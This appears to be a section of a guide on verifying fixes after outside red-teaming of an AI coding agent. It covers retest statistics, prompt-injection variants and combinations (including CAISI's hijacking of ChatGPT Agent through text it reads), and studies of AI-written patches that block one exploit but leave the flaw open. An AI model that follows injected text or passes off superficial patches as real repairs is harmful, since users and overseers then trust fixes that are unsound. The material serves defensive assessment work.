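Before the company tried to fix the password leak, it worked in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). If that were the exact rate, 53 attempts without a leak would be enough to show at 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. But 11 successes in 200 are also compatible with a true rate of about 3%, so the team should make nearly 100 attempts.

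A partial improvement is harder to judge. Suppose three of 200 attempts still produce the leak after the fix. If the fix had done nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. The fix may well have helped, but the weakness is still there.

### Why repetition doesn't stop an attacker who adapts

The 3/n rule assumes that future attempts will be like the ones in the test, but an attacker who fails with one wording will try another.

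Suppose the fix always blocks the original malicious comment, but one of 50 possible rewordings still works 80% of the time. The team tries the original comment 300 times without success and reports an upper limit of 1% on its success rate. An attacker who tries each rewording twice needs only 100 attempts and has a 96% chance of finding the one that works.

The team would have learned more by spreading its 300 attempts across different wordings. Even then, it would have tested only the wordings it thought of, and developers keep finding new ones. OpenAI writes that it is discovering new attack strategies internally, before they appear in real attacks, as it works to protect its Atlas browser agent from prompt injection.

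The team should therefore also give a person or an AI agent a fixed number of hours to get around each important fix, and let them change tactics after every failure. UK AISI's work with OpenAI is an example of this kind of repeated testing. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them in response, and UK AISI attacked again. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

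OpenAI says that, towards the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to make attacks work across many forbidden requests, and set off many warnings while developing them. Such a result can show a company how much work an attacker would need and whether anyone would notice, which the success rate of a fixed script can't.

### Variants and combinations

For each serious entry, the testers look for the same fault elsewhere. If the agent's upload tool never checks whether the customer agreed to an upload, they examine every other tool that sends data out. If a malicious comment in a package works, they try the same attack in an email and a web page. Because the testers have now read the register, the company should report these findings separately from the six new ones from the blind segment.

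The team should also test weaknesses in combination. The 28 open entries and six new findings make 561 possible pairs, too many to test one by one. The testers can instead write down what an attacker needs to use each weakness and what the attacker gains from it, then test the pairs in which one weakness supplies what the other needs. For example, a new finding might be that the agent opens any customer's file if somebody types its exact name. That seems minor if nobody can guess the names, but the register already lists the weakness that makes the agent reveal them.

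In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought attackers couldn't use them because of the product's other protections. After further analysis, CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through the text it reads. The combination worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

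The testers had newly discovered these vulnerabilities and initially underrated them. A company's staff can also underrate a weakness, then leave the entry in the register for a year. CAISI's team included experts in both ordinary computer security and AI agents, but a company with separate teams for these may never compare their entries. Outside testers should therefore read the low-rated entries as well as the serious ones.

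### Why a claimed fix may not be a fix

A weakness can remain even when the attack in the register no longer works, so the company may mistakenly believe that it has fixed the weakness. Studies of AI-written software repairs illustrate this problem.

Le and colleagues asked AI models to repair 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. They checked whether each repair stopped the crash and passed the tests that the project's maintainers had added with the real fix. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they tried, stopped the crash in 90% of cases but passed the maintainers' tests in only 61%.

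One of the bugs was in range(), a function in the programming language PHP that lists the values between two endpoints. PHP crashed when one endpoint was a number and the other was an empty list. The maintainers corrected the faulty check of the endpoints' types. A cruder patch could also stop the crash by rejecting any pair in which one endpoint isn't text, but it would then reject a number paired with a digit written as text, which PHP is supposed to accept. Both patches pass the tests that PHP had before the bug was fixed.

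The existing tests were generally a poor guide to whether a repair worked. All three models passed them about 95% of the time or more, but passed the maintainers' new tests only 44% to 61% of the time. A company that reruns only its usual tests after a repair may therefore miss remaining problems.

A patch that fails a maintainer's test may still protect the product from attack, as the PHP example shows, and some of these tests may be too narrow. *PatchBench* better separates failures to stop attacks from failures to preserve the program's intended behavior. On its 213 tasks, the best three AI agents stopped the one known exploit more than 97% of the time, but only 75% to 82% of their patches also withstood related inputs that crash the unpatched program. Roughly half passed when the researchers also checked that the program still behaved as intended.

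*PatchBench* describes a case from an older benchmark in which the mistake was in the compiler for the programming language mruby, but the crash happened later, when the program ran. The agent added a check where the crash appeared, which stopped the reported attack on one function but not a similar attack on another. *PatchBench* deliberately selects vulnerabilities whose proper repair lies away from the visible crash, so its results are probably worse than they would be for average vulnerabilities.

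Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports improving results in repairing the 63 planted flaws from DARPA's contest. An AI coding agent correctly repaired 33 in the 2025 test, and the best setups repaired about 45 in early 2026.

Another result from Le and colleagues suggests how to organise a retest. In projects written in Go, giving Claude Sonnet 4.0 a readable program that triggered the bug raised the share of its repairs that stopped the crash from 69% to 95%. The share that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%. Seeing an attack apparently helped the model much more with stopping that attack than with repairing the fault properly. The outside team should therefore withhold a few variants of the attack until the company has finished its fix, then test the fix against them. The team should give the company those variants immediately after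 the test, or before the fix if anyone is using them in real attacks.

### The dispute over 1Password's study

The password-manager company 1Password reported worse results in August 2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recent vulnerabilities that needed complex repairs. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour.

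*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (1Password, 2026) reports that only 26% of 6,080 patches met this standard. Another 20% closed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour. The remaining 54% left it open, introduced a new one, or did both.

The security firm Trail of Bits published a critical review in September. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to test the work, and the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Of the 3,067 patches Trail of Bits examined, 2,634 (86%) blocked the supplied exploit, but the firm says in its review that this figure is far too generous a measure of successful repair.

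In 1Password's own breakdown, the models succeeded 31% of the time when they received only correct guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong, so misleading prompts don't explain most of the failures. This addresses part of the criticism, but it doesn't show how the models would have done with more reasoning and unrestricted testing.

The grading is another weakness. Mierczuk and colleagues had the same two AI models grade the patches and averaged their verdicts, with people reviewing some disagreements. The evidence is also limited to six vulnerabilities, despite the thousands of patches, and the models' success rates differed greatly among those six.

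Some critics of FLAWED have a stake in the dispute. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in a patching programme that FLAWED criticised. Hussain, who used to work there, still thinks FLAWED has serious errors and objects that it describes comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review".

The study also lacks a proper comparison with human programmers. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, the first human fix was defective in both of the projects where this can be checked from the paper. Two cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are a reason to retest human fixes as carefully as AI ones.

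The study's 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI repairs fail in general, but even its critics accept that blocking one exploit doesn't prove a vulnerability is gone. For example, etn.se's *AI:s säkerhetspatch knäcktes på en sekund* reports that researchers at TrendAI took less than a second to get around a security patch for LiteLLM, which connects companies' systems to AI models. The project's history showed that AI had helped write the patch. Attackers were already trying to exploit the vulnerability to steal passwords for cloud services.

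### When is a fix verified?

The company and the testers should agree in advance on what a fix has to pass. For the coding agent, they could require all of the following:

- The original attack fails in an agreed number of attempts, based on how often it worked before.
- Variants that the company's engineers haven't seen also fail.
- A tester can't get around the fix within an agreed number of hours.
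- The agent still does the legitimate work that the fix might have affected.
- The version that customers use contains the fix.

The legitimate work matters because the easiest way to stop the password leak might be to prevent the agent from reading package comments at all. Customers who need those comments would then ask the company to turn off the protection.

The team needs to check the version customers use because it has been attacking a frozen copy. The company may have repaired that copy but missed one of its products, or the repair may behave differently alongside other recent changes.

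Some repairs won't be ready before the assessment ends. The contract can reserve a few days a month or two later for the team to return and test them. Until then, the company should describe those weaknesses as fixed but unverified. A weakness in the model itself may never be fully fixed. In that case, the report should give the attack's success rate before and after the change, and how long the tester needed to get around the change.

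### The final report

Readers of the final report need to know who found each weakness and what state it is in now. These are separate questions, because the team may have missed an entry that the company has since repaired. A table can answer both. In the example, it might look like this:

| Weaknesses | Still work | Not reproduced | Fixed and verified | Fixed but unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
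| Rediscovered | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Known but missed | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Disclosed early | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| New | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Marked as fixed before the test | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 23 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 42 |

Two weaknesses in the bottom row still work, including the file deletion, so their fixes failed. The company had believed, and may have told its customers, that both were gone. For any weakness the team didn't reproduce, the report should state how many times the team tried and whether the company's engineers also failed to reproduce it.

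The report should include the same table for each severity level. It should also give the rediscovery rate both as 9 of 24 and as the corrected 9 of 21, which excludes three entries that turned out not to work. Variants and combinations the team discovered after the unsealing go in a separate list.

### What redaction can hide

The company can remove the instructions, the exact locations and the names of affected customers from the public version, because a detailed description of 23 working attacks would help criminals.

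But redaction can also mislead readers. The company could truthfully announce that outside experts found 15 weaknesses in its agent and that it has fixed 16 of the 42 they examined. Readers wouldn't learn that the experts missed six of the eight most serious sealed weaknesses, that nobody had verified seven of the 16 fixes, or that two earlier fixes had failed.

Publishing the totals would correct this without giving attackers much help. Very specific counts can be riskier, since an attacker who reads "one serious open weakness in the payment system" knows where to look. The company can publish counts by severity immediately and counts by component after the repairs.

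Assessors in past evaluations have had different amounts of freedom to describe what was cut. After METR published its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed the kinds of material it had redacted: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

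The terms of the METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI were more restrictive. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the assessors couldn't independently disclose the redactions. They could still say publicly that they hadn't verified OpenAI's fixes, and they said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

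For a staged-disclosure assessment, the contract should let the outside team publish the following without the company's approval:

- The number of weaknesses in each cell of the table, in total and by severity.
- What kinds of material the company removed, and whether the removals affect the conclusions.
- Which conclusions rest on the company's word alone, including any claim that it has fixed something.
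- Whether the team had the time and access it needed to test the whole register.
- Any important disagreement with the company about severity.

The company can still ask the team to delay publishing a particular count if doing so would expose customers to attack. The third party that holds the register should decide whether the request is justified and set an end date for any delay. If the company insists on a summary that the team considers misleading, the team should be free to say so and to withdraw its name.
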